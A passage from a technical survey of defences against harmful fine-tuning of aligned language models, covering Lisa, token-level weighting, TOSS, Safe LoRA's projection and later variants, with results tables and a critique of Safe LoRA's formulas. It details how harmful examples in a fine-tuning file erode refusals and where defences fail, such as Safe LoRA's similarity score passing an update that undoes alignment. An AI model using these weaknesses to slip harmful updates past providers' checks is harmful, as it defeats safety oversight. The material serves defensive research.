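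Alternation alone did not help much with such short safety phases. With 10% harmful examples in the customer's file, 51.6% of answers to malicious prompts were harmful after ordinary training, 48.4% after alternating 100 and 900 steps, and 46.0% after alternating 500 and 500. Huang's team observed that the model moved a long way from its previous state in each phase, and suspected that this was the cause. They therefore added a penalty on the distance moved. If $f$ is the loss on the safety data and $h$ the loss on the customer's data, the two phases solve

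$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; f(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_t\rVert^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; h(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \tilde\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model at the end of the last customer phase and $\tilde\theta_{t+1}$ the model at the end of the safety phase that follows. The penalty pulls the model back with a force of $\rho$ times the distance it has moved. It adds about 8% to the training time.

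The team tested different values of $\rho$ on SST-2, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, again with 10% harmful examples. They used a Llama 2 7B base model that they had aligned themselves with question-answer pairs labelled safe in BeaverTails.

| $\rho$ | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 95.4 |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 96.3 |
| 1 (default) | 40.9 | 95.1 |
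| 10 | 36.3 | 94.5 |

On this easy task, a strong penalty lowered accuracy by about one point. The effect on GSM8K varied by model. At the default strength, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9% for Llama 2 and from 6.6% to 2.4% for the smaller OPT-2.7B, but rose from 24.3% to 28.0% for Mistral. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* found that Lisa produced safer answers than simple mixing (84% safe on HEx-PHI, against 74%) but was less accurate on GSM8K (16.7%, against 35.0%). Because the penalty applies to all movement of the model's weights, it also limits the changes needed to learn the customer's task.

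### Lisa on clean and contaminated files

All of these files contained harmful examples. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on a clean version of SST-2, 34.9% of answers were harmful with Lisa and 34.6% without it. The rate was about 34% for a model trained only on the safety data, so the clean file had added almost no harmful answers for Lisa to prevent.

In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) tested Lisa on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had much better refusal training before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on seven tasks, including Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K, and replaced 0%, 5% or 30% of the data with harmful examples from BeaverTails. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench by keyword matching.

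When the fine-tuning data was harmless, Lisa was less safe than plain LoRA with no defence. Its attack success rate (ASR) reached 39% on the worst task, while plain LoRA and another defence, Vaccine, stayed between 12% and 25%. Harmfulness scores were 1.91 to 3.04 with Lisa and 1.84 to 2.64 with the other two. When 30% of the data was harmful, Lisa was safer than plain LoRA. On Alpaca, ASR was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% with plain LoRA, and the harmfulness scores were 2.01 and 3.53. General knowledge and conversation scores barely differed between Lisa and plain LoRA.

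The direction of the results is more believable than their exact size, since they are averages over three seeds and both measures agree. The paper gives Vaccine's ASR with 30% harmful data as 41% to 58%, but also as 38.5% on Alpaca, which is outside that range. Some of the printed answers begin by finishing the user's sentence, which suggests that the test left out the chat template. Leaving it out would raise ASR for every method.

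Hossain and colleagues do not explain why Lisa did worse on harmless data, but the safety data are a likely cause. Lisa's original recipe takes them from BeaverTails, and the toolkit seems to have kept that choice. The GR-SAP experiments showed that even BeaverTails pairs labelled safe can weaken refusals, probably because some of them answer provocative questions. A tenth of Lisa's training steps use such data. These answers are an improvement when the other training data are openly harmful, but they may be the most damaging part of the training when the other data are harmless.

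Lisa with its default settings therefore looks like a poor choice for a customer with clean data, since it can reduce both safety and accuracy. It makes more sense for a provider who expects harmful examples to get past the content screen. Better safety data might change this, but neither paper tests Lisa with carefully selected refusals.

### Weighting parts of an answer

A single answer can contain both useful and risky text, which a weight for the whole example cannot separate. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* therefore gives each short stretch of an answer its own weight. A guardrail model, meaning a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations, reads the answer up to that point and estimates the probability $V$ that it is safe. By default, it does this every five tokens. The loss for each token in the stretch is

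$$V \cdot L_{\text{CE}} + (1-V)\,\lambda\, L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original aligned model. The model thus imitates text that the guardrail considers safe, and stays close to its old behaviour on text that it considers unsafe. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term.

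The paper's most realistic test used GSM8K with 5% openly harmful examples and no added safety data. The model was again Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Method | Safe answers, HEx-PHI (%) | Safe answers, AdvBench (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.5 | 90.2 | not given |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.2 | 4.2 | 33.0 |
| Removing examples the guardrail flags | 41.8 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
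| Weighting by stretch | 85.5 | 95.0 | 36.4 |

Weighting by stretch left the model safer than it had been before fine-tuning. But the team chose $\lambda$ on this same test. Only 71% of answers to HEx-PHI were safe with the strongest of the four values they tried.

The method has little effect when the training data is harmless. On GSM8K, the guardrail's estimate stays near 1 throughout, so the loss reduces to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The paper also proves an upper limit on how harmful the fine-tuned model can become, but the limit depends on how far the model has moved from the original. The proof bounds that distance with an expression that divides by the smallest value of $1-V$. This value is close to zero for harmless text, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

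The harmful examples in the mixed file probably helped, because the method keeps them as a kind of safety data, training the model to react to them as the aligned model would. A clean file has no such examples. The closest case in the table is the file with flagged examples removed, and training on it still cut the share of safe answers on HEx-PHI from 75.5% to 41.8%. Harmful examples that the guardrail missed may have caused part of this drop, and the GSM8K problems may have caused the rest. The paper also varies the share of harmful data down to 0%, but the remaining data in that experiment appear to be safety examples, so it does not show what happens with an ordinary customer's file.

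*Antibody* (2026) probably has the same weakness, although it weights whole examples. It gives an example more weight the higher the probability the model assigns to the example's answer relative to a refusal. Nearly every harmless example scores high on this measure, so the weights would do little to single out the ones that erode refusals.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, go further and delete individual tokens from the loss. Their method, TOSS, trains two reference models, one on harmful data ($\theta^h$) and one on useful data ($\theta^u$). Each token $y_j$ of an answer to a prompt $x$ gets the score

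$$S(y_j) = \log p_{\theta^h}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log p_{\theta^u}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the useful model gives it 0.1, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is 0. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the file together and excludes the highest-scoring 10% from the training loss. Those tokens stay in the context, but the model is not trained to produce them.

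On SEAL's mixed dataset, Llama 3 trained with TOSS had a win rate of 87.5% on HEx-PHI and 68.4% on SlimOrca, compared with 68.8% and 57.4% for SEAL. The comparison favours TOSS because its harmful reference model was trained on Anthropic's red-teaming data, the same source as the unsafe part of the customer's file. A provider would rarely have harmful data that matches a customer's file so closely, and a harmless file has no unsafe part to match.

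TOSS's preliminary analysis is more relevant to harmless data. The fine-tuned model moved furthest toward the harmful reference model in the first few tokens of its answers, where refusals normally begin. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss improved safety but made the model less helpful, because those tokens carry information about the task. Penalising changes to the first five tokens can reduce helpfulness even more. In the GSM8K test with 5% harmful data, a defence of that kind, with settings tuned for other models, reduced accuracy to 12.4% and left almost no answers safe.

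*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) restricts particular words instead of positions. It weights each token in the vocabulary by its relevance to safe behaviour, selects the highest-ranked tokens, and penalises changes in their probabilities, with larger penalties for tokens with larger weights. Unlike a guardrail's score, this penalty doesn't depend on finding anything harmful in the customer's file, so it should still apply when every example is harmless.

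## Safe LoRA: projecting the fine-tuning update after training

Safe LoRA modifies a finished weight update, unlike mixing, filtering and reweighting. A provider can therefore apply it to a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. Hsu and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2024, and several later methods build on it.

### The projection, step by step

For each weight matrix that LoRA adapts, the method subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's:

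$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Hsu and colleagues call $V$ the alignment matrix. It contains every difference between the two models, including chat style and the ability to follow instructions as well as refusals. They assume that the directions in which $V$ changes the weights form a safety subspace, meaning that these directions carry the model's safety behaviour.

The next step builds a projector onto that subspace. A projector keeps the part of something that lies in the chosen directions and removes the rest, as a shadow on the floor keeps a lamp's position in the room but not its height. The standard formula is

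$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

Computing the inverse took 2.17 seconds per matrix on an Nvidia H100 card, so Hsu's team replaced it with a faster version,

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $V$. This took 0.0086 seconds, and the paper's main results use it. The saving matters less than the factor of 250 suggests. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 64 adapted matrices in these experiments, so the exact version would take a little over two minutes, and a provider would need to run it only once per aligned model.

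Safe LoRA then compares the finished update $\Delta W = AB^\top$ with its projected version, using cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\Delta W\rVert_F}.$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, Safe LoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. Otherwise it keeps the update unchanged. The provider can also choose in advance how many layers to project, and the method then projects those with the lowest similarity. Safe LoRA projects only some layers because projection also removes part of what the model learned about the customer's task.

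Since $CAB^\top = (CA)B^\top$, the edit only changes $A$. The update keeps its low rank and takes up no more storage than before.

None of these steps uses a training example, a prompt or a gradient, so the method needs no data. It does need the base model's weights to compute $V$. Hsu's team also tried replacing the base model with a copy of the aligned model, fine-tuned on a few harmful examples until it stopped refusing, and the results were very similar in all 11 categories of harm. *S3LoRA* (2025), which works from the LoRA update alone, notes that if someone has already tuned the aligned model for a special domain, the safety subspace may no longer match the model that the customer starts from.

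### The formulas on a two-by-two matrix

A small example shows that the exact and fast versions do very different things. Let

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $V^\top V$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, its inverse has 1/4 and 1, and multiplying by $V$ on both sides gives

$$\hat C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The numbers 2 and 1 play no part in this. For any square $V$ that has an inverse,

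$$V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = V\,V^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I.$$

The columns of an invertible matrix span the whole space, so projecting an update onto that span would leave the update unchanged. The similarity would therefore be 1 in every layer, and no layer would fall below the threshold.

The fast version gives a different matrix. Here $\lVert V\rVert_F = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so

$$C \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.79 & 0\\ 0 & 0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

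$C$ stretches one direction and shrinks the other, so it is not a projector, which would keep or remove each direction. Its effect also depends on the size of $V$. If every entry of $V$ is a hundred times smaller, the diagonal of $C$ becomes 0.018 and 0.0045, and multiplying an update by $C$ nearly erases the update.

The similarity score does not reflect this, because cosine similarity ignores length. An update that changes both coordinates by 1 has length 1.41. The larger $V$ turns it into (1.79, 0.45), which has length 1.85, while the smaller $V$ turns it into (0.018, 0.0045), about 1% of its original length. The similarity is 0.86 in both cases.

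The score is also the same for an update and its negative. Suppose fine-tuning exactly reverses the alignment training, so that $\Delta W = -V$. Adding this update to the aligned model's weights gives back the base model, which has no refusal training. But $-V$ is as similar to its projection as $V$ is, with a score of 0.94 in the example with 2 and 1, so Safe LoRA would leave the update unchanged at either of the usual thresholds, 0.35 and 0.5. A LoRA update has too low a rank to equal $-V$ in a real model, but the example shows that an update with a high score can be unsafe.

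### What this implies for real models

The exact version is an identity in practice only if real alignment matrices are invertible. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) measured the rank (the number of independent directions) of the difference between instruction-tuned models and their base models. In Gemma 2B, the differences in the attention layers' query matrices had ranks 2 to 9 below the full 2,048. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they were 28 to 1,788 below the full 4,096. Almost all the other matrices had full or nearly full rank.

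A matrix that is short of full rank has no inverse, so the formula fails as written, but the pseudoinverse, a standard substitute, gives the projector. That projector would still leave 2,308 of 4,096 directions unchanged for Mistral's most deficient query matrix, and nearly all of them for most of the others.

That measurement did not include Llama 2, but Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, tried to compress the difference between Llama-2-7B and its chat version into a few directions. With 128 directions per matrix, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.56 to 5.68 and GSM8K accuracy from 22.7% to 17.8%. Chat training had evidently changed the model in many more than 128 directions per matrix. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) likewise found that safety training of all the weights produced relatively high-rank changes across layers.

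The exact version should therefore do little or nothing, yet Hsu and colleagues report that both versions restored safety. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, Llama 2 had a harmfulness score of 4.66 with no defence, 1.18 with the exact version and 1.055 with the fast one. An identity matrix would have left the score at 4.66. Rounding may explain the exact version's lower score, because calculating $(V^\top V)^{-1}$ greatly magnifies small errors when $V$ stretches some directions much less than others. The computed matrix could then differ a great deal from the one in the formula. Hsu and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

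For the fast version, the question is how much it shrinks an update. The factors by which $C$ stretches or shrinks its main directions are its eigenvalues, which were 1.79 and 0.45 in the example. For an $n$-by-$n$ matrix $V$, their average is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(VV^\top)}{n\,\lVert V\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert V\rVert_F^2}{n\,\lVert V\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert V\rVert_F}{n},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is also the root-mean-square entry of $V$, roughly the typical amount by which alignment training changed a single weight. Those changes are tiny. According to *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), most weights changed by less than 0.002 in most of the 13-billion-parameter models fine-tuned from Llama 2 that it examined. If Llama-2-7B-Chat is similar, $C$ multiplies the average direction by about 0.002 or less, which removes some 99.8% of it.

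This is a deduction from the formula and a typical weight change, and it concerns only the average. The eigenvalues of $C$ sum to $\lVert V\rVert_F$, which would be about 8 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and a typical entry of 0.002. If $V$ were concentrated in a few directions, $C$ could preserve or even enlarge an update in those directions. The high ranks make extreme concentration unlikely but do not rule out a few strong directions.

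None of these studies reports the length of the update before and after projection, which would settle the matter. The closest measure in the Safe LoRA paper is a score based on the distance between the original and projected updates, averaged over layers. A score of 1 means that projection changes nothing. Llama 2 scored 0.80 after training on Alpaca and 0.45 after training on only harmful examples. Hsu's team took the low score as a sign of training in an unsafe direction. But the distance grows whether projection shrinks the update or changes its direction, so the score cannot distinguish between the two.

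The behaviour of the projected models fits near-erasure well. In the test with only harmful examples, Hsu's team projected every layer, and the scores came out almost equal to the original model's:

| Model | Measure | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness score | 1.058 | 4.66 | 1.055 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MT-Bench | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness score | 1.097 | 4.637 | 1.10 |
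| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MT-Bench | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |

Llama 3's MT-Bench scores most clearly suggest that projection removes more than unsafe changes. Fine-tuning raised the score and projection removed the gain, though differences of this size on MT-Bench could partly be noise. When the team fine-tuned all of Llama 2's weights instead of using LoRA, projecting the whole change also returned the scores to their original level.

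*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) later reported a similar result after applying the fast formula to models fine-tuned on three harmless tasks in turn. In one sequence, fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's ASR on HarmBench from 52.1% to 76.2%. Projecting every matrix lowered it to 50.4%, close to the original model's already high rate.

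With a threshold of 0.5, projection only partly restored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's original behavior. Fine-tuning had raised its ASR from 5.8% to 38.3%, and projection cut it to 20.3%, undoing 55% of the change. Its refusal rate on a hard set of harmless OR-Bench prompts had fallen from 72.4% to 11.1%, and projection raised it to 43.7%, undoing 53%. Projection thus reversed the changes in safety and over-refusal by almost the same proportion, as one would expect from cancelling part of the update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure the updates' length or the projected models' performance on the three tasks, so their evidence is indirect too.

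Near-erasure would also explain why Hsu's team got the same results with two different substitutes for an unaligned model, since the direction of $V$ hardly matters if $C$ removes almost the whole update. The Safe LoRA paper lacks the natural control, which is to delete the update in the same layers and check whether the model behaves differently. Some later methods still flag individual layers but drop the projection. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) deletes the flagged layers' updates, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) blends them with those of a model tuned on safety data.

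### Results on harmless data

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on two harmless datasets, Alpaca, with 50,098 records, and a set of 1,000 dialogues with summaries. The original models were poor at summarizing dialogues. To test safety, they used the harmful requests that Qi's team had assembled, measuring the attack success rate (ASR) by keyword matching and scoring harmfulness with GPT-4.

Each cell below lists figures for the original model, the model after ordinary LoRA training and the model after Safe LoRA, in that order. Task performance is the MT-Bench score for Alpaca and the Rouge-1 score for the summaries. Rouge-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

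| Model and data | ASR (%) | Harmfulness score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 3.03 → 86.67 → 6.67 | 1.058 → 2.25 → 1.09 | 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama 2, dialogues | 3.03 → 9.70 → 3.94 | 1.058 → 1.27 → 1.061 | 34.0% → 49.57% → 50.96% |
| Llama 3, dialogues | 6.36 → 7.27 → 6.97 | 1.097 → 1.16 → 1.15 | 28.66% → 49.04% → 47.64% |

Safe LoRA's most striking result is on Alpaca, where it undid nearly all of the damage as measured by the harmfulness score. The fall in ASR from 86.67% to 6.67% probably exaggerates the effect. When Hsu's team trained the same model on dialogues mixed with harmful examples, its harmfulness score was higher (2.63), but its ASR was only 45.45%. GPT-4 must therefore have rated many of the answers that counted as successful attacks after Alpaca training as fairly harmless. The keyword list also counts any answer containing "illegal" or "Hello!"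 as a refusal.

The ASR figures for Alpaca may also come from a much smaller test. There are 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and the paper's other rates match whole numbers of answers out of 330. All four rates in its Alpaca comparison (86.67%, 83.33%, 80% and 6.67%) also match whole numbers out of 30, which would be an odd coincidence if all 330 prompts were used. If the team used a single category here, ASR fell from 26 of 30 answers to 2 of 30.

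Fine-tuning had done unusually severe damage. Training for five epochs with a batch size of 5 makes about 50,000 weight updates, compared with roughly 400 in a single epoch at Qi's batch size of 128. A customer who used fewer epochs or larger batches would have less damage to repair.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 5.06. Safe LoRA improved safety and also raised the MT-Bench score to 5.62, recovering a little under half of the loss. Because fine-tuning had made the model worse at conversation, there was no improvement to preserve, so this experiment cannot show whether Safe LoRA keeps the gains customers want from fine-tuning. Elsewhere, the paper reports different scores for Safe LoRA on Alpaca, 1.05 for harmfulness and 6.35 on MT-Bench. Those are practically the original model's scores, so perhaps the team projected more layers in that run, but the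 paper does not explain the difference.

The dialogue summaries are a better test of the trade-off, because fine-tuning clearly helped. Llama 2 gained about 16 points of Rouge, and Safe LoRA kept all of them while cutting the number of successful attacks from 32 to 13. Fine-tuning had done little harm to Llama 3's safety, so Safe LoRA had little to repair. The share of successful attacks fell from 7.27% to 6.97%, a difference of one prompt. Llama 3 also lost 1.4 points of Rouge, about 7% of its gain from fine-tuning. With only 200 test summaries, both that loss and Llama 2's 1.4-point rise with Safe LoRA could be chance.

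The paper's evidence of a large benefit on harmless data comes from one model and one dataset. Hsu's team left out Llama 3's results on Alpaca because the model's ASR rose by only about 3 points at a sensible learning rate. They also fine-tuned a Gemma model on the harmless dialogues. Without any defence, its ASR fell slightly, from 2.12% to 1.52%. They did not measure over-refusal.

### Choosing how many layers to project

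A "layer" in these experiments is a single adapted matrix, so Llama 2 has 64 layers, two in each of its 32 blocks. Hsu's team varied the threshold for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogues and 100 openly harmful examples, and found that projecting more matrices generally made the model safer but its summaries worse. They chose a threshold of 0.35, which selected 7 matrices, or about 11%.

At that point, ASR fell from 45.45% to 8.79%, while Rouge fell from 50.66% to 49.79%. The paper's text says the harmfulness score fell by more than 2, but the results show a fall from 2.63 to 1.297, and a score of 2.63 cannot fall by 2 on a scale whose minimum is 1. For Llama 3, the team projected about 35% of the matrices, which cut ASR from 20.61% to 10.30% and lowered Rouge by 0.3 points. They suggest that Llama 3's weaker alignment makes its alignment matrix less effective, so the method has to project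 more.

Projecting more layers does not always reduce task performance. When the team raised the share of harmful data to 30% and then 50%, they projected 18 and 34 matrices. Rouge was 48.92% and 49.71%, compared with 49.67% in the matching run with 7 projected matrices. The model therefore summarised dialogues about as well with more than half of the matrices projected. If projection nearly erases an update, the remaining 30 matrices must have been enough for this task. Summarising short dialogues may not require much change to the model, and performance on a harder task might fall more.

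The right threshold also varies between settings. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, note that the released code uses 0.5 by default. When they tried 0.35 on their own fine-tuned models, it selected very few matrices and made almost no difference. A provider therefore has to test the model at several thresholds, on both harmful requests and the customer's task, which requires data even though the projection itself does not. These tests involve no retraining, but somebody still has to generate and judge the answers.

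### The comparison with mixing

The Safe LoRA paper reports an ASR of 6.67% on Alpaca with its method, compared with 80% for mixing. In every experiment, the team set the number of safety examples in the mixing baseline at 10% of the 100 harmful examples, so they added only about ten from Bianchi's collection. That is a reasonable number for a dataset of 100 examples but negligible for one of 50,000.

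The paper's own results for Llama 2 show how much this matters:

| Training file | Share of safety examples | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, mixing (%) | ASR, Safe LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 9% | 95.76 | 1.21 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 dialogues + 100 harmful examples | 0.9% | 45.45 | 10.30 | 8.79 |
| Alpaca | 0.02% | 86.67 | 80.00 | 6.67 |

When safety examples made up 9% of the data, mixing had the lower ASR, although Safe LoRA had a marginally better harmfulness score and a higher MT-Bench score (6.34 against 5.74). At 0.9%, the two were close, and mixing did slightly better on Rouge. Mixing failed only when safety examples made up one in 5,000. The files also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of the share of safety examples, but ten in 50,000 are too few to test mixing fairly. The same objection applies to the paper's other baseline, which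 added equally few safety examples with a secret trigger phrase and left ASR at 83.33%.

Hsu and colleagues attribute the failure to Alpaca's size, and call it a drawback of mixing that larger datasets need more safety examples. But Bianchi's published collection, which the team already had, contains 2,483 examples. That is enough for a 1% share of Alpaca, about 500 examples, or for the 3% share that the team cites from Bianchi's work, about 1,500.

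Results for other models are mixed at the 0.9% share. On the dialogues with harmful examples, Llama 3 had an ASR of 8.48% with mixing and 10.30% with Safe LoRA. On Gemma, mixing reduced ASR only from 93.33% to 90.61%, while Safe LoRA reduced it to 32.42% but lowered Rouge by 3.5 points. These results are weak evidence of how mixing would perform on clean data, because the files contained 100 harmful examples for every ten refusals. A fair comparison for a customer with harmless data would require fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca with several hundred safety examples and measuring both over-refusal and ASR for each method.

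## Independent tests of Safe LoRA and of the safety subspace

*SafeMERGE* comes closest to such a comparison, because it trains on harmless data and uses both Safe LoRA and mixing as baselines for its own method. The team fine-tuned four aligned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. They tried Safe LoRA thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. For mixing, they added between 100 and 2,500 of Bianchi's safety examples and kept the safest version, which had 2,500.

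### Harmless maths and medical questions

The table gives the share of DirectHarm4 requests that the model answered harmfully, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Task accuracy is in brackets.

| Model and data | Original (%) | LoRA (%) | Safe LoRA (%) | Mixing (%) | SafeMERGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 5.0 (22.7) | 27.8 (27.4) | 10.2 (26.2) | 7.5 (26.0) | 7.5 (27.0) |
| Llama 2, PubMedQA | 5.0 (55.2) | 12.5 (72.6) | 10.7 (71.4) | 12.2 (71.2) | 8.1 (72.2) |
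| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 11.3 (73.8) | 28.3 (78.2) | 15.1 (77.9) | 12.5 (77.4) | 8.8 (78.5) |
| Llama 3.1, PubMedQA | 11.3 (74.4) | 23.5 (78.8) | 16.7 (78.3) | 11.8 (78.5) | 9.1 (79.0) |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 18.2 (58.4) | 25.3 (70.1) | 22.3 (74.4) | 13.7 (72.7) | 8.2 (72.9) |
| Qwen2, PubMedQA | 18.2 (73.6) | 26.0 (79.6) | 19.5 (82.8) | 12.5 (80.0) | 8.5 (80.3) |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 14.2 (54.6) | 22.1 (77.0) | 19.4 (78.1) | 12.5 (77.8) | 10.1 (78.4) |
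| Qwen2.5, PubMedQA | 14.2 (73.2) | 20.2 (78.8) | 17.1 (79.1) | 13.1 (79.2) | 11.1 (79.5) |

Safe LoRA made the model safer in all eight cases, but it undid anywhere from 24% to 83% of the damage. On average, harmful answers fell from 23% after fine-tuning to 16%, compared with 12% for the original models. Any loss of accuracy was small. The largest relative loss was on GSM8K, where Llama 2 lost 1.2 of the 4.7 points it had gained from fine-tuning. Both Qwen models became more accurate after projection, so plain fine-tuning had probably moved their weights too far.

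Mixing was safer than Safe LoRA in seven of the eight cases, and its accuracy was at most 2.8 points lower. Hsu's team had found the opposite on Alpaca, using about ten safety examples in 50,000. The 2,500 safety examples used here were only 1.2% of PubMedQA but a much larger share of GSM8K.

These figures seem noisy. With 100 safety examples, Llama 2 answered 26.0% of the requests harmfully after training on PubMedQA, twice the rate with no safety examples. The team also chose the best settings for each method partly by its results on the same tests, which makes every defence in the table look better than it is. They did not measure over-refusal.

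SafeMERGE flags layers by the same similarity score as Safe LoRA, but does not project them. It blends the customer's update $\Delta W_f$ with the update $\Delta W_s$ from a copy of the model fine-tuned on safety examples:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s.$$

The best values of $\alpha$ were 0.8 for the Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen2, so the flagged layers kept most of the changes from the customer's fine-tuning. Much of the benefit must therefore come from adding refusals rather than removing unsafe changes. That would also explain why three of the models were safer after fine-tuning than before. A provider can train the safety copy once and reuse it for every customer.

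### One threshold, very different results

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on two smaller models in their paper introducing CSULoRA, a rival method. They trained the models on 19,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, with a single random seed, and used the default threshold of 0.5. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench by keyword matching.

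On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ASR was 60.58% after plain LoRA and 62.12% after Safe LoRA, a difference of eight prompts. The projection therefore did not improve safety, and it lowered task performance by 2 points. On Gemma-3-4B-it, Safe LoRA cut ASR from 48.85% to 4.04% with no loss in task performance. Projecting some of Gemma's matrices seems to have restored refusals, while the rest of the update preserved performance on the customer's task. The projection cannot have erased the whole update, because the model would then have lost the 8 points it had gained on the task.

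Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a similar difference between models on harmless tasks. A threshold of 0.5 undid about half the damage in Llama 3 but did not help Mistral, whose average ASR over three sequences of tasks was 72.4% with Safe LoRA and 69.6% without it. Raising the threshold to 1.0, so that every matrix was projected, returned Mistral to about its original ASR.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used higher thresholds, 0.85 and 0.95. It also had to replace Mistral-7B-Instruct with Zephyr-7B as the aligned model because Mistral gave poor results, and concluded that projection needs a sufficiently strong aligned model.

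The way the similarity score is calculated may explain why no single threshold suits every model. For an update spread evenly over all directions, the score is the mean of the factors by which Safe LoRA stretches each direction, divided by their root mean square. It therefore depends only on the alignment matrix, not on what the model learned from the customer's data. If the alignment matrix were square and filled with random noise, the score would be about 0.71 for almost any update. A threshold of 0.5 would then select no layers, and one of 0.8 would select all of them. Real alignment matrices are not pure noise, but a fixed threshold can still select many layers for one pair of models and few for another.

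### CSULoRA: shrinking the update by degrees

CSULoRA does away with the threshold. It starts from the same alignment matrix $V$, and finds the main directions in which $V$ changes a layer's outputs and the main directions of input to which those changes respond. On each side, it keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the squared size of $V$. These define two projectors, $P_L$ for outputs and $P_R$ for inputs, which split the customer's update $\Delta W$ into four blocks:

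$$D_1 = P_L\,\Delta W\,P_R, \qquad D_2 = P_L\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R),$$

$$D_3 = (I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,P_R, \qquad D_4 = (I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R).$$

$D_1$ lies inside the supposed safety subspace on both sides, $D_2$ and $D_3$ on one side only, and $D_4$ on neither. CSULoRA looks for a new update $X$, with blocks $X_1$ to $X_4$, that stays close to the old one but has less in the last three blocks:

$$\min_X\; \tfrac12\lVert X-\Delta W\rVert_F^2 + \tfrac12\big(\lambda_2\lVert X_2\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_3\lVert X_3\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_4\lVert X_4\rVert_F^2\big).$$

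The blocks are perpendicular to one another, so the problem separates into one small problem per block. Setting the derivative for block $b$ to zero gives $X_b - D_b + \lambda_b X_b = 0$, and hence $X_b = D_b/(1+\lambda_b)$. The complete solution is

$$X = D_1 + \frac{D_2}{1+\lambda_2} + \frac{D_3}{1+\lambda_3} + \frac{D_4}{1+\lambda_4}.$$

The penalties come from the update itself. If $E_b$ is the squared size of block $b$ and $E$ the total over all four blocks,

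$$\lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_1 + 0.05\,E}.$$

Suppose the four blocks hold 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the squared size. The denominator is 0.55, so CSULoRA keeps 73% of the second and third blocks and 85% of the fourth. If the first block held only 1% and the others 33% each, the denominator would be 0.06 and CSULoRA would keep only 15% of each of the other blocks. The penalty is capped at 20, so CSULoRA always keeps at least about 5% of a block. The last step compresses the result to the original LoRA rank, which makes the result slightly inexact.

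The next table compares the methods on the contaminated data. Task performance is the average score on IFEval, which checks whether answers meet explicit constraints such as a word limit. Safe Pruning LoRA deletes the updates of ten suspect layers, and SaLoRA restricts the update during training.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, ASR (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, task (%) | Gemma-3-4B, ASR (%) | Gemma-3-4B, task (%) |
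|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.69 | 73.57 | 2.50 | 76.50 |
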